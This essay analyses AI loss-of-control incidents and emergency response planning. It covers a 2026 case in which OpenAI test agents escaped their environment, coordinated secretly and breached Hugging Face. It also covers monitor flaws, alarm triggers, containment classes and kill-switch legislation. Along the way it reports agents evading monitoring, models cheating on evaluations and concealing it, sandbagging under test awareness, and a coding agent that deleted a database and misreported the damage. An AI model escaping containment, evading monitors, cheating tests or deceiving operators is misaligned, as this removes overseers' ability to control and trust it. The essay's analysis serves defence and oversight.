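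Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI assistants made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small alterations that agents had made as experiments. Still, the researchers say a similar investigation would have been impossible in the same time without AI. The invented laboratory's fourth planning assumption was that engineers can investigate without the models they are shutting down, and it would already have failed here.

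OpenAI set further limits on the investigation, which covered only the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but the researchers state that, apart from exceptions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

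According to The Decoder, METR considers a thorough investigation to require running every model involved, obtaining complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but did not get to run every model or search the training data. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for independent scrutiny on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

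These limits matter most for judging the response. The outside researchers confirmed what the agents did and how many took part, but the account of the May observation, the 27 June decision and the July clean-up comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but as part of the response team that OpenAI and its lawyers had hired. Much of the account embarrasses OpenAI, though, which makes it more credible than a flattering one would be.

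### OpenAI's revised plan

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving agents to its existing response plan. It addresses several of the gaps that the incident exposed:

- Triggers based on severity. The company is defining which behaviours staff must report and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which its staff had seen before July.
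- Named teams. The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part, so that one team's observation is less likely to stay with that team.
- Decision rights. It will state who may pause an activity, isolate systems, order containment, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI had no such explicit rule for this kind of incident when testing resumed on 7 July.
- A time limit. The 30-minute limit for showing that an alarm is false applies to the most severe alerts.

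The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. With the time limit for a decision, this allows up to an hour between the finding and a pause, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. In August, OpenAI was still building tools that can stop tests across the company by type of agent or task, and a mechanism that ends a test if nobody answers the alert.

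Whether the 30-minute rule would have changed the decision on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders that day had an explanation, which was that the alarm came from an approved test. If that is enough to call an alarm false, they could have followed the new rule and let the test continue. The rule works better with the new triggers, which would require a response to unauthorised coordination between agents whatever test it came from.

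OpenAI also paused part of the training of models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and by late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. This is some evidence that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work after an incident, but weaker evidence that a single engineer would do so in the middle of the night, before anyone knows there is an incident.

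### The claim of more than a day's warning

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. The software covered much of the company's training and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. The claim of more than a day's warning is about the expanded version OpenAI was using by late August.

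Monitoring could plausibly have caught the agents in time. They set up their new message board about 60 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and many wrote openly in their reasoning that they were doing something unauthorised. Even if a monitor had taken a full day to detect this, there would have been more than a day left to act.

However, for its retrospective reviews, OpenAI improved the monitor specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had already occurred. OpenAI does not say outright that the deployed version includes the same improvements, but it was expanding that version at the same time and for the same reason. It expects that future incidents may look different, so a better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

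OpenAI also does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If a test launched 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 20 false alarms to check, which would take ten hours at 30 minutes each. They would either pause tests constantly or start dismissing alarms quickly, which would bring back the problem of 27 June.

METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, and published a summary on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had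 not verified this.

The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it does not refute a claim about the late August version. It shows that switching on the old monitor for every test might not have been enough. The public can check little of this because OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently reveal what it had removed.

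The claim is therefore believable for a repeat of the July incident but largely untested for anything else. It also concerns only detection. OpenAI actually had two weeks' warning of the breach from an alert raised by its monitoring tool, but people decided to carry on.

### Whether capabilities had outgrown the plan or the basics were missing

One explanation is that the agents had become too capable for the measures meant to contain them. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. They also worked together in ways that OpenAI's staff had not expected. Wijk and colleagues found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached on their own. The METR and Redwood researchers believe that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to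 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The other explanation is that OpenAI lacked ordinary monitoring and communication. IANS Research, a cybersecurity advisory firm, takes this view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI could have passed on an observation from May and extended an existing monitor to the riskiest tests without new technology. It had also given many of its agents the same password, a practice that security teams have discouraged for decades.

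Both explanations are partly right, but missing basics better explain why the response failed. Less capable agents would probably not have got out of the environment or into Hugging Face, however careless the monitoring was. Capability also explains why responders had only hours once the break-in began, but not the failure to respond in the weeks before. The agents did not hide the message board from the team that saw it in May or prevent anyone from stopping the test on 27 June.

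AISI's quick containment of its own July incident supports the same conclusion, but that incident was far smaller and does not show that AISI's team would have coped with 700 agents.

Later disclosures suggest that the problem extended beyond one test and one company. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement on 28 July to say that its agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it added that agents in unrelated research had used other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as May. On 31 July the software developer Simon Willison mentioned an "embarrassing cyber incident" at Anthropic without giving details (Willison, 2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed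 that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The clearest failures to stop agents are in OpenAI's own statements, which say that staff allowed a test to continue in June and overlooked a model version until 29 July.

The two explanations also overlap. The staff on call in June may have thought a hacking test was harmless because earlier agents had never got far outside one. If so, they were relying on a planning assumption that had been true of older models, and nobody had told them it no longer held. The mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, since OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May had evidence against the assumption a month before the staff on call made their judgement.

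## Deciding that an emergency has begun

The responders who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had an alert and knew its source, but had no agreed rule for deciding whether it was an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold of this kind anywhere in the industry. A trigger provides such a rule, and its reliability depends largely on what people observe.

### Capability, behaviour and effect

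A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, usually as measured by a test. A behaviour trigger depends on what a model has done, such as connecting to a forbidden computer, even if this harmed nobody. An effect trigger depends on damage or disruption, such as stolen data or a failed power supply. The table gives rough judgements.

| | Capability trigger | Behaviour trigger | Effect trigger |
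|---|---|---|---|
| How early it goes off | Often before a model's release, and months before any incident | Weeks to minutes before serious harm | After harm has begun |
| How often it errs | Usually no emergency follows; tests may also understate what a model can do | Many false alarms, and many misses where monitoring is patchy | Rarely wrong that something has happened, often unclear about the cause |
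| How fast it goes out of date | Months | Months to a few years | Many years |

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet, behaviour that could have triggered an emergency response. AISI detected its July incident through an effect, when its security team noticed data transfers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), staff then reviewed the test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists among the changes real-time monitoring, which lets staff react to behaviour while a test is running.

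Each kind of trigger suits a different response. A high test score is a good reason to put more people on duty but not to shut anything down, because nothing has happened yet. Suspicious behaviour justifies a pause. Serious damage justifies a full response even before anyone knows whether an AI system caused it.

### A warning scale and a deleted database

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies drew up lists of warning signs to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this method for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They call a behaviour to watch for an "indicator" and documented evidence of it an "indication". They propose seven indicators:

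- Scheming: covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, human operators or other AI systems.
- Deception: creating false beliefs by misstating or leaving out important information.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, tools or human help beyond what people have allowed.
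- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right during training.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over a period of use.

They combine these with a severity scale, here in shortened form:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
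| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, High | Consistent patterns across real uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, Emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

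A coding agent's deletion of a company's production database in 2025 meets criteria for both Level 2 and Level 4 of the scale. After the deletion, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the data could not be restored. It was an isolated incident in real use that people quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and the company suffered measurable harm, all of which are criteria for Level 4. The full table joins its criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so an engineer on duty cannot tell whether meeting one criterion is enough.

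The rating also depends on why the agent made its false claim about restoring the data. Language models often make confident false statements by mistake. If this was such a mistake, the evidence for deception is weaker and Level 4 is harder to justify. Nobody could settle that question in the first half hour of an incident, so a plan's first step should not depend on the answer.

The underlying problem is that the scale measures both how common dangerous behaviour has become worldwide and how serious a particular case is. A minister deciding whether to fund a response team needs to know how common the behaviour is, while an engineer handling an incident needs to know how serious it is. The distinction between research and real use also makes some incidents hard to classify. AISI's July incident happened in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents acted against real people.

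Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level the world has reached, and they leave responses to later publications. They also warn that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and there may be too little time to contain them. The scale is therefore more useful for briefing officials than for starting a response. To turn it into triggers, a planner would have to attach an action to each level and say exactly which criteria are sufficient.

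### Counting incidents from public posts

Judging how common such behaviour is requires data from outside the laboratories. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has built an observatory that searches online posts for incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the AISI-funded prototype, which collects posts on X that mention an AI system, contain words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. An inexpensive AI model discards most of the irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scores the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and the researchers merge posts about the same event.

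Between October 2025 and March 2026, this process reduced 3.4 million posts to 183,420 possible reports and then to 698 separate incidents. In a trial on 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

Few of the 698 incidents resemble loss of control in the strict sense. An incident needed a score of at least 5 to be included, and 516 scored exactly 5. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, though some caused real damage, including a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service. They accept that misunderstood instructions could explain the worst cases just as well as scheming.

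Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in October to 319 in March. Possible reports rose only 1.7-fold, so incidents per report nearly tripled. That ratio accounts for the growing volume of posts about misbehaving AI, but not for other changes in reporting. For example, users may have become better at attaching convincing screenshots. Several new agents also came out during those months, and nobody outside the companies knows how many runs people started. If runs rose fivefold, the number of incidents per run stayed about the same. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, because many businesses cannot post their transcripts.

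The total number of incidents matters to a response team even if the risk per run has not changed, because five times as many incidents need roughly five times as much attention.

The newest figure makes the trend less clear. It comes from OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary that uses "loss of control" in a weak sense. The summary puts the observatory's count for July 2026 at more than 300, nearly double June's and close to the 319 for February and March. If the counting method stayed the same, the count must have fallen by about half in the spring before it recovered. But the observatory may have changed its method, which would mean the figures are not comparable.

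### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents complete one million runs, one of which starts a real emergency. A monitor that catches 99% of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

- True alarms to expect: 1 × 99% = 0.99
- False alarms to expect: 999,999 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000
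- Chance that a given alarm is real: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

A monitor that caught every real emergency would still raise about a thousand false alarms for each true one. Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.01%, there are about 100 false alarms for each true one, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to 1%. But lowering the rate usually makes a monitor miss more real cases. To reduce false alarms, AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests, and it warns that the monitor may still overlook some cases.

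Whether staff can cope depends on how quickly the alarms arrive. Checking a thousand alarms at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. If the million runs take a year, staff receive fewer than three alarms a day. If the runs take one day, the developer needs more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts to check that day's alarms.

False alarms also cluster in certain kinds of work, such as hacking tests, which set off far more of them than ordinary office work does. OpenAI's responders may therefore have been right on 27 June that their alert was probably harmless. But they were wrong to let the test continue for that reason, because a pause would have caused little disruption.

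### Graded triggers

The cost condition for preparing can be adapted to a single response:

**cost of the action < chance that the alarm is real × loss avoided by acting now**

Suppose that acting early in a real emergency prevents $10 million of damage. Acting on the first alarm would then avoid an expected loss of about $10,000, which justifies pausing one run but not closing a research department. Suppose a second check confirms 95% of real emergencies and only 2% of false alarms. It would leave about 20 false alarms and raise the chance that an alarm is real to 4.5%. These figures are also invented.

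| Evidence so far | Chance that it is real | Expected loss avoided | An action worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | 0.1% | $10,000 | Pause the run, at a cost of $100 |
| A second check agrees | 4.5% | $450,000 | Disconnect the test environment, at a cost of $50,000 |
| Investigators find the agent on outside computers | 90% | $9 million | Shut down all research computers, at a cost of $2 million |

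Pausing after every alarm is worthwhile even though 999 in 1,000 pauses are unnecessary, because the pauses cost about $100,000 in total and avoid an expected loss of $9.9 million. They also give staff time to do the second check before the agent acts again. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows similar reasoning.

The calculation only works if the first step causes little disruption and can be reversed. Pausing an agent that summarises documents meets both conditions, but pausing one halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may meet neither, so each type of work needs its own first step. The second check must also be able to catch the first check's mistakes. Two monitors built on the same AI model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be little extra evidence.

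A plan can also grade an event too low. At OpenAI, only the highest severity level, P0, alerts the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). In October the company disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened its monitoring. It rated neither case P0, and neither run stopped automatically. A lower grade probably looked reasonable because the agents were not attacking anything. But when a laboratory loses its monitoring, it also loses the behaviour triggers that depend on it. A better rule would grade such an event by the alarms that staff might now miss rather than the damage so far.

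### When staff learn to ignore alarms

Pausing too often creates the opposite risk, because responders who have seen many false alarms come to expect another and may well dismiss a real emergency. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees a similar problem with coding agents, where constant requests for approval tire users and make them pay less attention to what they approve.

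If the first pause is automatic, a tired responder cannot prevent it but can still end it too soon. Airport screeners can also become inattentive because they rarely see real weapons, so security services insert images of fake ones into the X-ray display to give them something to find regularly. A laboratory could likewise mix invented emergencies into its alarms and record how many its staff catch. This adds to the workload, but it would reveal inattention before a real emergency occurs.

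A long record of only false alarms is weak evidence that a rule is useless, because in the example a good rule would produce about a thousand false alarms before its first correct one. Making the pause less disruptive or the second check faster is usually safer than deleting the rule.

### Why tests wear out as triggers

Capability triggers produce fewer alarms, but the tests behind them become less useful as models improve. Once a model reaches the top of a scale, as GPT-6 Astra did with OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, developers can rely on expert judgement, but then outsiders cannot tell what would count as crossing the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold. He accepts the company's decision that its newest model did not reach it, but wants to know what result would have.

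Models can score too high on a test by cheating. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so planners cannot correct the scores by assuming that cheating rises with ability. Someone has to check how a model obtained its result before planners rely on it.

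A test can also understate a model's dangerous capabilities if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model could hold back on such a test, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make the tests weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use.

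AISI reported on 2 December that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model did not necessarily behave differently in those runs. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring whether it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

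A test is unreliable when a model behaves differently depending on whether it thinks it is being tested. A model that suspects a test everywhere could not use that suspicion to behave well only in tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that some models mistook real conversations for tests, so the 96% would be more informative beside the corresponding figure for ordinary use.

A model may act differently when it expects people to be watching, which can also affect triggers based on its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. One of them is that models write down their reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous limit was about six. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*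 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some of the changes came faster than AISI had anticipated. A trigger that depends on reading a model's reasoning may therefore stop working within months. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide.

An emergency plan should treat high and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities differently. If a model demonstrates a dangerous ability without cheating, it has that ability, and the result should trigger the plan. A low score may mean only that the model held back, so it should not cancel a warning from another source or justify sending responders home.

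### What reporting laws add

Governments depend on developers to tell them about most incidents inside laboratories. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The invented laboratory's plan includes that 24-hour deadline, along with the two-day and five-day deadlines from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. The code also allows ten days for reporting deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

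These reporting duties give officials information that no single company has. If three developers report similar behaviour in the same month, a government can warn other developers and prepare its own response. A legal duty also requires each company to decide in advance who judges whether an event is reportable, which is a large part of setting a trigger for an emergency response.

But the reporting periods start only when a company knows something has happened. In OpenAI's case, even a 24-hour period would have started about eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also consider reporting periods of two to 15 days too long for emergencies, because responders may need information within hours or minutes.

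Most near misses still go unreported. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May probably would not have qualified under either rule, even though it was the most useful early warning of the incident.

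The laws also apply mainly to developers. SB 53 does not require a business to report that its agent deleted its database unless the business also develops such models. Nor does it require reports from someone running a downloaded open-weight model at home. The observatory can catch some of these cases if somebody posts about them. Other laboratories will learn little from California's reports because the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. A developer that wants help during an incident should therefore call the authorities and any affected companies as soon as a second check confirms the alarm, without waiting to find out whether the law requires it.

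## Containment measures and the authority to order them

Once a second check has confirmed an alarm, responders have to choose how much to switch off. The options range from pausing one agent, which inconveniences a few engineers, to cutting a region's electricity, which can kill people. Gruetzemacher describes his 2026 framework as the first to match types of loss of control with proportionate containment measures.

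### Circuit breakers and escalation

The framework first classifies an incident by its cause. An accidental loss of control arises from many systems reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, or from dependence on AI that has grown over years, without any AI system working against people. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental incidents and authorised escalation for adversarial incidents.

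A circuit breaker is an interruption set up in advance that triggers without a decision at the time and can be quickly reset. American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and they stop it for the rest of the day if the index falls 20%. Electricity grids and nuclear reactors have similar mechanisms. An AI developer could limit how many actions its agents take per minute and automatically disconnect any that exceed the limit. Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker must fail safe, meaning that the AI system is disconnected if the mechanism itself breaks.

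Escalation is designed to take longer. Someone with authority orders each step, harsher steps need more senior approval, and every step stays in force until responders have verified that the system is no longer a threat. Gruetzemacher takes the idea from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy.

A badly set circuit breaker can make a crisis worse, and even a successful stop may leave the hardest work to do. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. It had closed the market twice, and investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt. At Fukushima Daiichi, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But the fuel still needed cooling, and the tsunami then knocked out power to the cooling systems.

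The two approaches differ most in how they restart AI systems. A quick reset restores useful services after an accident, but after an adversarial incident it gives the system another attempt. Responders may not know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell. In one of his accidental scenarios, the combined behaviour of many AI systems looks like an attack, although none of them intends one.

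The July incident involving OpenAI's agents was neither clearly accidental nor clearly adversarial. The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to take power from people, but they found a new way to reach the internet within two days of OpenAI's reset. A cautious plan would stop any incident automatically and at once, as for an accident, and allow a restart only after someone has verified that the cause is gone, as for an adversarial incident.

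### From one task to the power grid

Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure more widely, for example by closing groups of data centres, cutting network connections or disabling robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity. He expects Class 2 measures to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose power over its future. As a rule of thumb, responders should use a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

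The table breaks the classes into smaller steps and adds rough judgements.

| Step | What it assumes | Whom it harms | When it is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one task or test (Class 0) | Staff know which task is responsible | A few engineers or customers | The same model misbehaves elsewhere |
| Withdraw a model from all users (Class 0) | The developer controls every copy | Everyone who depends on the model | Copies run on other people's computers |
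| Close one data centre (Class 0) | The system runs only there | All the data centre's customers, including those with no part in the incident | The system has spread to other sites |
| Close data centres across a region (Class 1) | Officials know which sites matter and can reach their operators | Banks, hospitals and public services that rely on cloud computing | The system runs on private computers or abroad |
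| Cut network connections (Class 1) | The system needs the network more than the responders do | Nearly everyone in the area | Separate copies can act without contact |
| Cut electricity (Class 2) | Computers stop before people come to serious harm | Everyone, above all the sick | Copies survive and restart when the power returns |

Cutting a region's electricity is a particularly doubtful way to shut down an AI. Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, so their computers would keep running while households lost power. Switching off the power inside the building would work faster and harm fewer people, if staff can get in and operate the switch by hand.

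Responders might also have to go from shutting down one data centre to restricting a country's networks, with few steps in between. Gruetzemacher thinks that an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three others. He also describes a short period in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that responders can identify. A targeted shutdown could work during that period but be useless a week later.

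This complicates escalation, because careful approval takes time and delays matter most at the beginning. A plan can reduce the problem by letting staff take the smallest steps without approval, as the two engineers in the hypothetical laboratory are allowed to do.

Delay is harder to avoid with the most drastic measures. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence and the highest political approval before anyone orders Class 2 measures, but he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. He suggests that infrastructure operators may need protocols for shutting down by default if they cannot reach the people in charge. Such a default would be dangerous on its own because a storm can also cut communications, so operators would need separate evidence of an AI emergency before shutting down.

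### Why no global option is dependable

If an AI system had already spread around the world, closing individual data centres would not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that might have global reach. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, and considered only a system about to cause a catastrophe.

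Nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer lists four assumptions behind using one against an AI system: the pulse would damage the right equipment, enough weapons would be available, the attack would hurt the AI system more than humanity's ability to respond, and other nuclear powers would not mistake it for an attack on them. Buildings shield equipment to an uncertain degree, and nobody can measure the real effect without setting off a weapon. Even if each assumption had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 6%. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that they all hold.

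**A global internet shutdown** would be difficult because the internet has no central switch. Its builders gave it many alternative routes, and much of it belongs to organisations outside the United States. A partial shutdown might slow an AI system's spread, but a capable system could find other ways to communicate, and people would lose many of the services they depend on. Responders would still have to find and delete the system, without using the internet themselves.

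One kind of specialised AI tool would spread through computer networks and compete with a rogue system for computing resources. A second kind would look for and delete copies of the system. Both ideas are speculative, and Vermeer warns that people could lose control of the tools too. Gruetzemacher thinks the second kind would probably need as much freedom as the system it pursued. He would use it to remove the threat after containment, because it cannot quickly cut off what the system needs to run.

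Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing this situation is the top priority. His findings mean that responders who let an incident become global have no dependable way to regain control, which is a strong argument for the early and fairly harmless steps. They do not show that containment in general is hopeless, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Gruetzemacher broadly agrees in his framework, but he reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and built on it, so the two assessments are not independent.

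### What a shutdown duty on one developer does not reach

A shutdown order works best for a model that only its developer runs, because stopping the service cuts off every agent that depends on it, whichever country the user is in. Several governments and legislators therefore want developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models, although this ability has limits.

A shutdown order does not help with open-weight models, which run on their users' own computers. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a shutdown law in July 2026 and accepts that the law as written would not affect these models. His office says he called this "a difficult problem" because a developer cannot really fix a model after releasing it onto the internet. He has not ruled out adding open-weight models to an alert system later.

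Developers can also lose track of copies of models that they never released. A model may run at a cloud company that sells access to it, on a thief's computers, or in a forgotten part of the developer's own network. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of its model while looking for it. An order to shut down "the model" therefore requires a current list of every version and where each one runs. Keeping that list up to date before an incident is much easier than assembling it during one.

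Finally, the work a model was doing still has to be done after it is shut down. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations still has to schedule them the next day. Switching the hospital to an earlier version could help, unless that version has the same fault. In July, OpenAI tried to shut down a whole family of related models, so a backup from that family would have stopped too.

### How resilience makes a shutdown affordable

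If hospitals and payment companies can work without a model, officials can afford to stop it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable. The earlier cost condition for responding to an alarm, rearranged, shows why:

**chance needed before acting = cost of the action ÷ loss avoided by acting now**

Suppose that shutting down a widely used model would avoid a $10 billion loss if the emergency is real. The figure is invented.

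| Society's preparation | Cost of the shutdown | Chance needed before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and payment companies have no substitute | $2 billion | 20% |
| They can work for a week with older software and paper records | $200 million | 2% |

In the earlier example of graded triggers, a second check raised the chance that an alarm was real to 4.5%. The prepared society could shut the model down at that point, while the unprepared one would have to leave it running and wait for more evidence. Preparation in hospitals can therefore shorten the response time even if monitoring doesn't improve.

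A backup is useful only if it does not depend on the same model. If two competing payment companies have both built their fraud checks on that model, for example, switching from one to the other would not help. Staff also need to practise the older methods, or they will forget them.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of small measures, such as keeping paper forms in a hospital, but it is less clear for his larger priorities, which include food, medicine and power for whole countries. He observes that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

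### Who may give the order

Each step needs someone authorized to order it and someone authorized to end it. The table shows one possible division of this authority, based on Gruetzemacher's principle that harsher measures need more senior approval.

| Step | Who orders it | Evidence needed | Time to decide | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one task | Software or any engineer on duty | One alarm | Seconds to minutes | An engineer who did not run the task |
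| Withdraw a model | The chief executive or a deputy | A confirmed alarm that involves more than one task | Within an hour | The head of security, with an outside check |
| Close one data centre | Its operator, or a regulator | Signs that smaller steps have failed | Hours at most | The regulator, after an inspection |
| Close many data centres or cut networks | A minister | Agreement between technical and intelligence agencies | Hours | The minister, with review by parliament or a court within days |
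| Cut electricity | The head of government | Independent confirmation that waiting would be worse | As soon as confirmation arrives | The head of government, one region at a time |

In June 2026, American officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities, but they lacked a suitable power, so the Department of Commerce used export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone, including customers in the United States, until 1 July. Lieu complained that the department had to use the law "awkwardly", according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. At the time, nothing required American developers to maintain a way of shutting down their models.

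Members of Congress proposed three bills in the following months. They are easy to confuse, but they give the decision to different people.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Developers must be able to shut down their largest models and must report incidents | Advanced models on sale in the United States must have a kill switch | NIST develops standards for tracking and monitoring agents |
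| Who decides on a shutdown | The company, or the homeland security secretary in an emergency | The company | The bill leaves this open |
| Progress | In the House since 23 July 2026 | A senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 | Sponsors announced it in early September 2026 |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the three. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. Lieu's published draft applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

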